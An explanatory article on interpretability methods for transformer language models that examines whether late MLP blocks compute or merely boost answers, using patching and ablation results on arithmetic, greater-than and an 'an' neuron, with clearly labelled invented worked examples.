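# Late MLP blocks and task-specific computation in transformers: what localisation shows and does not show

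## MLP blocks and the methods used to locate a computation

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most large language models. It is a stack of layers, each with two parts: an attention block, which moves information between positions in a text, and an MLP block (short for "multilayer perceptron"; many papers say "feed-forward block"), which processes each position separately. To learn how a model arrives at an answer, researchers often switch off one part, or replace its output with the one it gave on another text, and see how the answer changes. In many of these experiments, a few MLP blocks in the late layers (the second half of the stack) affect the answer most.

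Suppose two late MLP blocks turn out to be critical for a model to answer "42" to the prompt "17 + 25 =". Those blocks may compute the sum and store it, or earlier layers may have already computed it and the late blocks only adjust it, for instance by raising its score above those of other answers. Damaging the blocks would damage the answer in either case, so how to interpret the result depends largely on what exactly each kind of experiment measures.

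### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or numerals. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, a paper on a browser tool for inspecting models, give the example of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which needs four tokens for "Colosseum". The model turns each token into a vector of $d$ numbers, and the layers then revise that vector, always by adding something to it. If $x$ is the vector at one token position as it enters a layer, then

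$$x^{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attn}, \qquad x^{\text{out}} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{FF}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

where Attn is the output of the attention block at that position and FF the output of the MLP block. The running vector is the residual stream. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, take this way of looking at the network from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

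After the last layer the model multiplies the stream by an output matrix (the "unembedding"), which has one column $u_w$ for every token $w$ in the vocabulary. The product $x \cdot u_w$ is the score, or logit, of token $w$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Because the final stream is a sum, each score is a sum too:

$$\text{logit}(w) = x_0 \cdot u_w + \sum_{l} \text{Attn}_l \cdot u_w + \sum_{l} \text{FF}_l \cdot u_w$$

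Here $x_0$ is the token's initial vector and $l$ runs over the layers. So every attention and MLP block makes its own contribution to the score of "42". However, models rescale the stream before applying the output matrix, and the scale depends on the whole stream, so the sum is exact only if the scale is treated as fixed.

Only attention moves information between token positions, and each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The model computes a prediction at every position, but the new token comes from the prediction at the last one, which in "17 + 25 =" is the equals sign. An MLP block at that position can use the 17 and the 25 only if attention, in the same layer or an earlier one, has already brought information about them there. That information could be the two numbers themselves or a partly finished result.

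### The MLP block as keys and values

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, wrote the MLP block in a form that makes the work of a single neuron visible. Leaving out constant terms, it is

$$\text{FF}(x) = f(xK^{\top})\,V$$

$K$ and $V$ are matrices of learned numbers, each with $d_m$ rows of length $d$, and $f$ is a simple non-linear function such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Row $i$ of $K$ is a key $k_i$, row $i$ of $V$ is a value $v_i$, and the pair belongs to one neuron. (These keys and values have nothing to do with the keys and values inside attention.)

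The block takes the stream $x$ and multiplies it with each key. The result is large when the stream points in the key's direction, so a key works as a detector for some pattern in the input. Then $f$ turns each result into a coefficient $m_i = f(x \cdot k_i)$. Finally the block multiplies each value vector by its coefficient and adds them all up:

$$\text{FF}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{d_m} m_i v_i$$

Geva and colleagues report that MLP blocks hold about two thirds of a typical transformer's parameters. They studied a 16-layer model with $d = 1{,}024$ and $d_m = 4{,}096$ neurons per layer, for a total of 65,536 neurons. On a typical text, between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons had a coefficient above zero.

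A neuron's direct effect on the score of token $w$ is $m_i \, (v_i \cdot u_w)$. With ReLU, the coefficient $m_i$ cannot be negative, so the sign of the effect depends on the dot product of the value vector $v_i$ and the token's column $u_w$ in the output matrix. For example, if this dot product is 0.5 for "42" and −0.2 for "52", a coefficient of 3 raises the score of "42" by 1.5 and lowers that of "52" by 0.6. Geva and colleagues report a real case, neuron 881 in layer 15, whose value vector gives "part" the highest score of any token. Of the 50 training texts that gave this neuron its highest coefficients, 92% continued with "part", as in "owing in large part".

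The formula is consistent with both accounts of late MLP blocks. A neuron that raises the logit of "42" might have a key that matches a 17 together with a 25, in which case it helps to compute the answer from the question. Its key might equally match whatever direction earlier layers use to represent 42, in which case it strengthens an answer that was already there. The value vector could be the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires looking at the key and at what is in the residual stream when it reaches the block.

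### Reading intermediate states and direct effects

The logit lens takes less compute than any other way of inspecting the stream. It multiplies the stream after, say, layer 10 by the output matrix, as if layer 10 were the last, and ranks the tokens by their scores. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes the result as what the model would predict if nothing more were added to the stream. Repeating this at every layer gives a trajectory, which shows the layer at which "42" first scores highest.

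*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that on GPT-Neo-2.7B the logit lens is biased towards some vocabulary items until the very end of the network, and that it works poorly on several other models, including BLOOM and OPT 125M. The tuned lens applies a learned correction for each layer to the residual stream before decoding it. Neither lens shows whether the model later uses the information the lens finds. Lincroft and colleagues point out that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model does rely on may never appear as a top-ranked token. For example, in their own demonstration, the lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" only third at layer 20, at the token "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. Yet when they copied that state into a run on a prompt about the city of the Colosseum, the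 model's answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris".

The output matrix can also be applied to one block's contribution to the stream alone. For an MLP block in layer $l$, this gives the term $\text{FF}_l \cdot u_w$ from the sum above, which is the block's direct effect on the score of token $w$. Ferrando and colleagues call the technique direct logit attribution. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a single score means little and it is better to compare two tokens. For example, $\text{FF}_l \cdot (u_{42} - u_{52})$ is how much the block directly raises the score of "42" relative to that of "52".

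A direct effect leaves out everything the block does through later components, where a component is one attention head (a subunit of an attention block) or one whole MLP block. The total effect includes this. It is the change in the answer when the block's output is altered and everything after it responds. The two effects are nearly equal for the last layer's MLP block, since only the rescaling comes after it, but they can differ greatly for earlier blocks. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes two arrangements that a total effect cannot distinguish. Component A may affect the output only through component B, or A may affect the output directly while B reacts to A and boosts or dampens the signal. Distinguishing them requires path patching, which changes what A passes to one chosen recipient and leaves A's other connections as they were. The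 same question arises when B is a late MLP block, which may carry A's effect to the output or only adjust its strength.

### Ablation and activation patching

Ablating a component means replacing its output with an uninformative value and measuring how much worse the model's answer becomes. Three kinds of value are common. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over many texts, which Heimersheim and Nanda consider slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning inside the network. Resample ablation uses the component's output on one other text. The choice can change the result. Zeros in particular can put the model into states that never occur in normal use, and *reward-lens* (2026), a paper on a software library for studying reward models, says that zero ablation does so by construction.

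Ablation doesn't distinguish between the different things a component might contribute to an answer. Heimersheim and Nanda list some of the information in a model's activations as it completes "The Colosseum is in": that the text is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum, and that the sentence states a fact about a location. Removing a component hurts the answer if the component matters for any of these.

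Activation patching compares a model's behaviour on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as naming the Eiffel Tower or the Colosseum. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the method as three runs. The researcher first runs the model on a clean prompt and stores the outputs of its components, then runs it on a second prompt with a different answer. The third run repeats the second prompt but replaces one component's output with the stored one. If the answer moves back towards the clean one, the component is important for the difference between the prompts. This procedure is called denoising. The reverse, noising, inserts an activation from the second prompt into a run on the clean prompt to test whether the model still gives the clean answer. Noising is also called resample ablation.

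Restoring and inserting activations can pick out different components. Restoring a component's original value tests whether it is sufficient to bring the answer back, while inserting a value from another prompt tests whether the component is necessary to keep the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither property implies the other. If the answer requires both A and B, restoring A alone does not bring it back, because B still has its value from the other prompt, but inserting into either one breaks the answer. If either A or B is enough, restoring one brings the answer back, and inserting into only one does no harm, because the other still produces the answer.

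In their toy circuit for completing "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", an attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer uses the combination to raise the score for "Prize". Inserting activations from a different prompt shows that the head, the neuron and the two word vectors are all necessary. Restoring clean activations one at a time identifies only the neuron, because its clean output already includes the effect of the head. The same applies to any late MLP block. Its clean output depends on everything upstream of it, so a successful restoration does not show how much of the computation the block did itself.

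### The normalised patching effect

To compare blocks and models, researchers put the effect of a patch on a common scale. Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, use a version for inserted activations. Let $d$ be the score of the clean prompt's answer minus the score of the other prompt's answer, and call that other prompt the target. Then

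$$e = \frac{d_{\text{clean}} - d_{\text{patched}}}{d_{\text{clean}} - d_{\text{target}}}$$

At $e = 0$ the patch had no effect, and at $e = 1$ the difference reached its value on the target prompt.

All the numbers in this example are invented. The clean prompt is "17 + 25 =" and the target prompt is "17 + 35 =". Each answer is a single token, so $d$ is the score of "42" minus the score of "52". The patch takes the output of the MLP block in layer 20 at the last token position of the target run and inserts it at the same place in the clean run.

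| Run (invented numbers) | Score of "42" | Score of "52" | $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean: "17 + 25 =" | 14 | 8 | 6 |
| Target: "17 + 35 =" | 9 | 13 | −4 |
| Patched: clean prompt, layer-20 MLP output from the target run | 11.5 | 10.5 | 1 |

The effect is $e = (6 - 1)/(6 - (-4)) = 0.5$, which means this one block moved the score difference halfway from 6 to −4. The model would still answer 42, so a researcher who counted only right and wrong answers would record no effect. The score for "42" fell by 2.5 and the score for "52" rose by 2.5, which suggests that the inserted output carried some information about 52. If "42" had lost 5 and "52" had stayed the same, $e$ would still be 0.5, but damage to the clean answer alone could explain it.

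The same example can show both a direct and a total effect. Suppose the block's output directly adds 2 to $d$ in the clean run and −1.5 in the target run. Replacing the clean output with the target output then changes $d$ directly by −3.5. The total change was −5, so the remaining −1.5 came from later components reacting to the altered stream, if we again treat the final rescaling as fixed.

For patching in the restoring direction, Zhang and Nanda use the corresponding measure, $(d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{target}})/(d_{\text{clean}} - d_{\text{target}})$, which is 0 if the patch restored nothing and 1 if it fully restored the clean behaviour. If placing the clean layer-20 output in the run on "17 + 35 =" moved $d$ from −4 to −1, the measure would be 0.3. It need not equal the earlier 0.5, because the rest of the network is in a different state.

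An early block can also have a high $e$. Mack and colleagues had a model continue sentences like "The nurse said that" with a pronoun, and patched in activations from a run on a sentence with a different occupation. In their ordinary 24-layer comparison model, the MLP block with the largest effect was in layer 1, with $e = 0.94$. They patched all token positions, including the occupation's, so the patch most likely replaced the representation of "nurse" with that of, say, "engineer", and the other layers then processed the new word as usual. It seems very unlikely that layer 1 had already determined the pronoun.

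### Information about the instance and about the task

Both prompts in the invented example are additions. Whatever the layer-20 block contributes to recognising the text as an addition should be much the same in both runs, so swapping it changes nothing. The patch can only move instance-specific information, in this case whatever distinguishes 42 from 52. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds components that handle the difference between Merkel and Biden, but misses any that only establish that a country should come next. A different pair of prompts can target the task instead. "The Colosseum is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the country of" keep the landmark fixed and vary which fact the model has to recall.

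Changing the task usually changes the answer too, so it is hard to tell which of the two a block's output carries. Patching between prompts that differ in both can help. For example, one can take a block's output from a run on "50 − 8 =" and insert it into a run on "60 + 20 =". If the output carries the answer, the model's prediction should shift towards 42. If it carries only the operation, and later components still use it, the prediction should shift towards 40, which is 60 − 20.

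For ablations, the distinction depends on what the replacement value retains. Replacing a block's output with its average over many different additions keeps what those additions have in common but removes the particular sum. Using zero or an average over all kinds of text removes both. A large drop after zero ablation is therefore equally consistent with a block that encodes "42" and one that encodes only that a number comes next.

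### Four claims about the same blocks

"The computation is in these blocks" can stand for any of the following:

1. The model needs the blocks. Replace their outputs and the answer is lost.
2. The blocks suffice. Restore their clean outputs in a run on another prompt and the clean answer returns.
3. The blocks carry the answer. Their outputs contain the answer to this particular input, in a form that the rest of the model uses.
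4. The blocks compute the answer. It is not yet in the stream when the stream reaches them, and it is there once they have added their outputs.

People often infer one of these claims from another, and most of these inferences are invalid. A model also needs blocks that supply only the task, so needing a block does not show that the block carries the answer. A set of blocks can suffice without the model needing them, if another set can do the same job. Sufficiency is stronger evidence that the blocks carry the answer, at least when the two prompts differ only in their numbers, because the restored outputs must have contained something specific to the clean prompt. But that could be the 17 and the 25, which a later component still has to add. A large direct effect in favour of "42" over "52" would count against this possibility, since it means that the blocks' outputs already favour the finished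 answer without further processing by later layers.

The distinction between carrying an answer and computing it is the hardest to establish, because none of the methods above, used once on a block's output, shows what the block received. Combining the methods helps somewhat. For example, one can run the model on "17 + 35 =", insert the clean stream from just before the blocks, and hold the blocks' outputs at their "17 + 35 =" values. If the model now answers 42, the blocks did not have to compute it. Either the stream already contained it or another component computed it afterwards. If the model does not answer 42, the result is harder to interpret, because the blocks still push the output towards 52 and may outweigh an answer that had already formed.

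A late block can also compute only part of the answer, with the rest computed earlier. For example, the residual stream might reach the block carrying the last digit of the sum and its rough size, but not the sum itself, and the block might combine the two into 42.

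## The case that late MLP blocks compute and hold the answer

On this view, a model answering "17 + 25 =" first uses attention to bring the 17, the plus sign and the 25 to the last token position. MLP blocks in the later layers then combine them into 42 and add the result to the residual stream. Most of the evidence comes from arithmetic, where researchers can easily change the question while keeping the answer the same. The idea that later MLP blocks write answers came earlier, from work on ordinary text.

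### What triggers a neuron and what it promotes

Geva and colleagues took 160 neurons, ten from each of their model's 16 layers, and collected the 25 training texts that activated each neuron most strongly. They asked graduate students to describe what each neuron's texts had in common. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. In layers 1 to 9 the patterns were mostly shallow, and the texts often ended with the same word, such as "substitutes". Layers 10 to 16 had more semantic patterns. For example, one neuron in layer 16 responded to texts that were about television shows but shared no obvious wording.

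Geva and colleagues then compared these patterns with the value vectors. For each neuron, they took the training text that activated it most and checked whether the next token in that text was also the value vector's highest-scoring token. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never was. From layer 11 on, the match rate rose to as much as 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess. Even in the best layer, more than 96% of neurons failed, but the test is strict because it uses one text and accepts one token out of about 270,000. A rate of 3.5% is still almost 9,000 times chance, so at least some upper-layer neurons connect a pattern in the text directly to a likely next word.

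Other results from the same model are less favourable to this view. When Geva and colleagues decoded the stream just before each MLP block, its top token matched the model's final prediction about a third of the time in the bottom few layers, and increasingly often from layer 10 on. Adding the block's output usually didn't change the top token. When it did, the new top token was seldom the block's own first choice, and more often a compromise that neither the stream nor the block had ranked first. However, many words in ordinary text are easy to guess, so the model may not have needed much computation to predict them. Arithmetic is a better test, because the answer usually can't be guessed from the last few words of the question.

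### Swapping the numbers in a question

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, patched activations between arithmetic questions, mainly in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. They wrote pairs of questions that differ only in their numbers, such as "How much is 11 plus 7?" and "How much is 20 plus 35?". They ran the model on one question and copied the output of each MLP and attention block at each token position, one at a time, into a run on the other. They did this for all four basic operations, with numbers up to 300, and put two solved examples before each question so that the model would answer a reasonable share correctly.

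Let $r$ be the answer to the question that supplies the output, and $r'$ the answer to the question that receives it. If $P$ is the model's probability for an answer before the patch and $P^*$ its probability afterwards, the indirect effect (IE) of the patched block combines two ratios:

$$g = \frac{P^*(r)}{P(r)}, \qquad b = \frac{P(r')}{P^*(r')}, \qquad \text{IE} = \frac{g + b}{2} - 1$$

The ratio $g$ grows when the patch makes $r$ more likely, and $b$ grows when it makes $r'$ less likely. If the patch changes neither probability, both ratios are 1 and the effect is 0. In an invented example, a patch raises the probability of $r$ from 0.01 to 0.2 and lowers that of $r'$ from 0.8 to 0.2. Then $g$ is 20 and $b$ is 4, so the effect is 11. Neither ratio has an upper limit, and a rise from a very low probability can dominate the measure.

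In GPT-J, the effect was high in the first layer's MLP block at the tokens of the two numbers, as expected, because replacing that output amounts to replacing the number. At the last token, the effect was high in the attention blocks of layers 11 to 18 and in the MLP blocks around layer 20. When Stolfo and colleagues kept the numbers and swapped the operation instead, for example "sum" for "product", the effect was high in the same last-token attention and MLP blocks. This order fits the view that the late MLP blocks compute the answer after attention has brought the parts of the question to the last token.

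To put a number on the late site, they defined the relative importance of a set $S$ of MLP blocks as

$$\text{RI}(S) = \frac{\sum_{m \in S} \log(\text{IE}(m) + 1)}{\sum_{m \in M} \log(\text{IE}(m) + 1)}$$

where $M$ contains every MLP block at every token position. For $S$ they took the MLP blocks in the second half of the layers, at the last token only. In GPT-J their relative importance was 40.2%.

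The 40.2% figure is the late blocks' share of the summed logarithms of MLP effects, so it doesn't mean that they do 40% of the computation. The sum leaves out attention blocks, and the logarithm shrinks large effects relative to small ones. A block with an effect of 11 contributes $\log 12 \approx 2.5$ and a block with an effect of 1 contributes $\log 2 \approx 0.7$, so the ratio between them drops from 11 to about 3.6. Almost 60% of the sum comes from other MLP blocks, presumably in large part from the first-layer blocks at the number tokens.

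### Changing the question but not the answer

A late block could have a large effect in this experiment just because it passes on the two numbers. Stolfo and colleagues therefore repeated it with pairs of questions that have the same answer, such as 25 plus 7 and 14 plus 18. If a block's output carries the two numbers, the patch mixes numbers from different questions and should still disrupt the model's answer, but if it carries the sum, the patch replaces 32 with 32 and should have little effect.

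The relative importance of the late blocks fell from 40.2% to 4.4%, and the peak among the last-token MLP blocks moved from layers 19–20 to layers 14–18. The attention results hardly changed, and layer 13 had the largest effect in both versions. This suggests that the attention blocks carry the numbers in the question.

The effect formula still registers damage when the answers are equal. With $r = r'$ and $x = P^*(r)/P(r)$, it reduces to $\frac{1}{2}(x + 1/x - 2)$, which is zero if the patch leaves the probability unchanged and positive if the probability rises or falls. A fall from 0.8 to 0.2, for example, gives about 1.1. Effects are generally smaller than in the original experiment because no answer can rise from near zero. This smaller scale applies to all blocks, so it does not by itself explain why the late blocks' share of the total fell to about a ninth.

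This is good evidence that the late blocks' outputs depend on the answer far more than on the particular numbers that lead to it. It is weaker evidence that the blocks compute the answer, because a block that only boosted a 32 already present in the residual stream would behave the same way.

The other models showed the same pattern:

| Numbers in the question | Model | Late last-token MLP share, answer changes | Share, answer fixed |
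|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | GPT-J | 40.2% | 4.4% |
| 2 | Pythia 2.8B | 43.2% | 5.8% |
| 2 | LLaMA 7B | 36.1% | 7.5% |
| 2 | Goat (LLaMA fine-tuned on arithmetic) | 33.5% | 7.4% |
| 2 | GPT-J, numbers as words | 27.8% | 4.5% |
| 3 | Pythia 2.8B | 13.5% | 6.7% |
| 3 | Pythia 2.8B after fine-tuning | 24.7% | 13.6% |

LLaMA splits numbers into single digits, so the researchers gave LLaMA and Goat only questions with one-digit answers, which made the test less demanding.

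The last two rows come from questions with two operations, such as dividing one number by another and subtracting the result from a third. Before fine-tuning, the only important MLP site in Pythia 2.8B, apart from the early layers at the number tokens, was the last layer. Stolfo and colleagues then trained the model on such questions until it got about 40% of them right. After this training, the site in the middle-to-late layers appeared, and the late blocks' share rose from 13.5% to 24.7%. The site emerged together with the ability, which gives this view some support. But the share with the answer fixed also doubled, to 13.6%, so these blocks probably carry a good deal besides the final answer, perhaps the numbers themselves or intermediate results.

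### Number retrieval and factual questions

If the late blocks only strengthened whatever number the model was about to produce, they should matter for any question with a numerical answer. Stolfo and colleagues tested this with questions of the form "Paul has $n_1$ apples and $n_2$ pens. How many pens does Paul have?", which only require the model to copy a number from the prompt. The late last-token MLP blocks in GPT-J had a share of only 8.7%. Their share was 4.2% for factual questions, such as which country a city is the capital of, where the strongest effects were in early MLP blocks at the subject tokens.

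The number-retrieval result is probably the paper's best evidence against a general-purpose boosting role. It doesn't rule out a more specific boosting role, because an uncertain sum may need more boosting than a number the model can copy.

They also examined layer 19, whose MLP block had the largest effect of the late blocks on all of these tasks. The units they call neurons are the 4,096 coordinates of the block's output, not the hidden units of the key-value picture. They ranked the coordinates by their effect on each task and compared the top 400 across tasks. Two random rankings would share 9.8% of their top 400 on average, because 400 is 9.8% of 4,096.

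| Tasks compared (GPT-J, layer 19) | Overlap of the top 400 coordinates |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic in numerals and arithmetic in words | 50% |
| Arithmetic and number retrieval | 22–23% |
| Arithmetic and factual questions | 9–10% |
| Expected by chance | 9.8% |

Arithmetic in numerals and in words needs different output tokens ("7" and "seven"), so the 50% overlap suggests that the block represents something about the quantity, not only the token to be printed. The overlap with factual questions is no greater than chance. As Stolfo and colleagues note, the comparison ignores effect size, and a coordinate at rank 400 may have almost no effect.

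### From blocks to heuristics

None of this explains how a block might add two numbers. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the mechanism in the hidden neurons of Llama3-8B, and ran similar tests on Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They used bare calculations like "226 − 68 =" as prompts and kept only those the model got right.

They first found that three attention heads matter for all four operations. One copies the first number to the last position, one copies the operator, and one copies the second number. Performance didn't suffer when the researchers blocked earlier information from reaching the positions these heads copy from, so the heads appear to deliver the two numbers separately rather than a sum that earlier layers have already started. Next, they trained a linear classifier at every layer and position to read the answer from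 the residual stream. It succeeded only at the last position, and only from layer 16 of 32 on. Since their circuit consists almost entirely of MLP blocks from that layer on, they concluded that these blocks write the answer.

This comes closer to showing a computation than any patching result on its own, because it covers both the input and the output. But a linear classifier can miss an answer that is encoded nonlinearly, so the answer might exist somewhat before layer 16.

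Nikankin and colleagues looked for the neurons responsible by patching neurons one at a time and averaging each neuron's effect over many prompts. They kept the 200 neurons with the largest effects in each later layer, about 1.5% of the layer. Roughly 45% of the neurons important for an operation were important only for that operation, so the researchers made a separate list of 3,200 neurons for each one.

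They checked the result with a measure called faithfulness. Let $\text{NL}$ be the score of the correct answer divided by the highest score of any token. For a circuit $c$, with every component outside it replaced by its average output over arithmetic prompts,

$$F(c) = \frac{\text{NL}(c) - \text{NL}(\emptyset)}{\text{NL}(\text{full model}) - \text{NL}(\emptyset)}$$

where $\emptyset$ means that all components have been replaced. The circuit of all MLP blocks and the selected attention heads reached 0.96 on average: 0.97 for addition, 0.98 for subtraction, 0.90 for multiplication and 0.96 for division. Keeping only the top 200 neurons per layer in the later MLP blocks was enough for faithfulness to stay high.

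A circuit can have high faithfulness on a prompt that it answers wrongly. If the correct answer scores 14 and a wrong one scores 15, $\text{NL}$ is 0.93, and with $\text{NL}(\emptyset) = 0.5$ the circuit's faithfulness is 0.87. The 0.96 is also weaker evidence about MLP blocks than it may seem, because that circuit includes all of them. It mainly shows that few attention heads are necessary. The test with 200 neurons per layer is more informative, because it removes almost everything that the later MLP blocks would normally add.

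When the researchers plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of numbers up to 300, many of the plots had simple shapes. They sorted them into heuristics of the following kinds:

- range: a number in the question, or the answer, lies in some interval;
- remainder: it leaves a given remainder when divided by a small number;
- digit pattern: it has a given digit in a given place;
- equal numbers: both numbers in the question are the same;
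- several results: the answer to a division is one of a few otherwise unrelated numbers.

They assigned a neuron to a heuristic if at least 60% of the prompts that fit the heuristic were among the prompts that activated the neuron most strongly. They classified 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation this way. Some neurons directly raise the scores of suitable answers. For example, neuron 12,439 in layer 24 responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range, including 158, the answer to "226 − 68 =". Other neurons respond to only one of the two numbers, and their value vectors don't favour any sensible set of answers. These neurons probably supply features for later blocks.

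### One sum, several neurons

Going by their published classifications, four of the addition neurons should respond to "207 + 57 =". Neuron 10,226 in layer 16 responds when the second number is between 0 and 100. Neuron 1,463 in layer 17 responds to numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, as 207 and 57 both do. Neither neuron promotes 264 specifically, but a later neuron could compute the sum's remainder, 4, from the remainders of 207 and 57.

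In layer 31, neuron 9,208 responds to results between 240 and 270 and gives its highest scores to tokens from "250" to "259". Neuron 2,919, also in layer 31, responds to results with a 6 in the tens place, and especially those that end in 64. Its favourite tokens include "164", "464" and "263". Suppose a further neuron responds to even results. With invented contributions to the scores of four candidates, they might combine as follows:

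| Neuron | "164" | "254" | "263" | "264" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result between 240 and 270 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Result has a 6 in the tens place | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Result is even | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Sum | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

The neurons' summed outputs give "264" the highest score, even though no single neuron does. A real model combines far more neurons, so weak or slightly misplaced contributions can average out more. Geva and colleagues had found a similar effect in ordinary text, where an MLP block's top token differed from the top token of every one of its neurons in at least 68% of cases.

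If the account is right, removing a heuristic should hurt the sums it applies to more than other sums. On average, setting all neurons of one heuristic type to zero reduced accuracy on the matching prompts by 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and reduced it less on other prompts. Accuracy did not fall further partly because other heuristics still support the answer. For each prompt, the researchers then removed neurons whose heuristics applied to that calculation. This reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of important neurons whose heuristics did not apply.

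They also asked why the model sometimes gets a calculation wrong. Slightly more heuristics applied, on average, to the prompts it failed than to those it got right, so a shortage of applicable heuristics does not explain the errors. But the neurons' combined contribution to the correct answer's score was somewhat lower on the failed prompts.

Nikankin and colleagues repeated the analysis on intermediate versions of Pythia-6.9B, taken every 10,000 training steps from step 23,000 to the final step, 143,000. More of the final heuristic neurons appeared as training went on. At each checkpoint, neurons also in the final set accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' total contribution. Removing 25 applicable neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint, so they found no sign that the model had used a different method earlier in training. But Pythia-6.9B gets only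 30% of additions right and GPT-J 23%, compared with 97% for both Llama models. In the weaker models, the heuristics explain the minority of additions that are correct.

### Greater-than in GPT-2 Small

The input and output of late MLP blocks also look different in tasks other than arithmetic. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) studied sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model, should complete with a number above 32. The model's total probability for valid years was 81.7 percentage points higher than for invalid ones.

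They used path patching, taking replacement values from sentences whose start year was 01, for which nearly every end year is valid. The components with the largest direct effects on the output were MLP blocks 8 to 11 (counting from 0) and one attention head. Several heads attend to the start year and write that year into the residual stream at the last position. In the example, these heads raise the score of "32" above that of any other token. MLP blocks 9 and 10 instead raise the scores of the years after 32. Block 11 does much the same for roughly the first 50 years after the start year.

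So the heads supply "32" and the MLP blocks add "33 or later", which is hard to describe as boosting an existing answer. The late blocks don't all do the same job. The table shows how much performance dropped when Hanna and colleagues altered either a block's direct path to the output or its paths through later MLP blocks.

| MLP block | Drop, direct path | Drop, through later MLP blocks |
|---|---|---|
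| 8 | 14% | 39% |
| 9 | 28% | 32% |
| 10 | 56% | 16% |
| 11 | direct path only | none possible |

Block 8 mostly prepares information for the others. An ordinary ablation would show that it is important, but not how its role differs from block 10's.

When the paths in the circuit received normal inputs and all other paths received the 01 sentences, the model's probability difference was 72.7%, or 89.5% of the original. When the inputs were swapped, the difference fell to −36.6%, meaning that the model gave invalid years more total probability than valid ones.

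Most of the 3,072 neurons in block 10 made almost no difference. No single neuron could compute greater-than alone, because its activation only scales a fixed value vector, while the set of valid years changes with the start year. Adding up the contributions of the top ten neurons gave a rough version of greater-than. The heuristics for sums work on the same principle, in a different model and task.

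Hanna and colleagues could not explain how the neurons recognise the start year. When they removed all linearly readable information about that year from the output of the attention heads, the probability difference fell only to 64.7%. They also left open whether the blocks perform a calculation or look up a memorised list of later years. Either way, the late blocks would produce the answer, since a lookup in block 10 also turns "32" into something that was not in its input.

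The circuit also worked on sentences about an event that started in one year and ended in another, with 98.8% recovery, and on price ranges, with 88.9%. But it activated in some cases where it shouldn't have. Given "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", GPT-2 Small still predicted years after 32, when the start year should have been earlier.

### The "an" neuron

A single neuron can sometimes account for a late block's entire effect. The clearest example in GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, is neuron 892 of MLP block 31. On a prompt that leads up to picking an apple, the model gives " an" (with its leading space) a probability of 64%. With a lemon in place of the apple, it prefers " a". Replacing block 31's output in the lemon run with its output from the apple run recovers 49% of the difference between the scores of " an" and " a". Doing the same for neuron 892 alone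 recovers 50%.

A part can match the whole here because a block's output is a sum over its neurons, and their contributions can cancel. To use invented numbers, if some of the remaining neurons push towards " an" by 20 points and others push towards " a" by 21, restoring them all takes away one point. The effects need not add up exactly, because later layers respond non-linearly to the sum, but a difference of one point is small enough for this explanation. The figures therefore show only that the other neurons contribute almost nothing on balance for this pair of prompts.

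The neuron's value vector has a higher dot product with " an" than with any other token. Across about 10 million tokens of varied text, the model predicted " an" more often as the neuron's activation rose, and always did at the highest activations. So the neuron clearly promotes " an". It is less clear whether the neuron also determines the choice of " an", because its key points in much the same direction as " an". The neuron therefore responds to evidence for " an" that is already in the stream, and at least partly amplifies that evidence.

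### Newer models and fewer alternative routes

Experiments since 2025 have mostly used newer models, and some restrict where the computation can take place. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) studied additions of three numbers in Llama-3-8B. At each token position, they replaced the residual stream after the first 15 layers with its average over many sums with the same token there but different numbers elsewhere. The position of a 25 then still represents 25 in the context of an addition, but it contains no information about the other two numbers or any partial sum those layers had formed.

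For the next two layers, the last token could attend to the others, while the others could attend only to themselves and to a marker at the start of the text. After that, the last token could also attend only to itself and the marker. The model still solved 99.5% of the sums it could normally solve. When the averaging covered 16 layers instead of 15, performance collapsed. Llama-3-8B can therefore add three numbers almost without combining them before the middle of the network. This shows that the later computation is sufficient, but the intact model could still do some of the work earlier.

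The same arrangement worked less well for other operations. For multiplying two numbers, it preserved 71.0% of the correct answers in Llama-3-8B and 50.3% in Llama-3.1-8B. This kind of restriction harmed performance more in Pythia and GPT-J.

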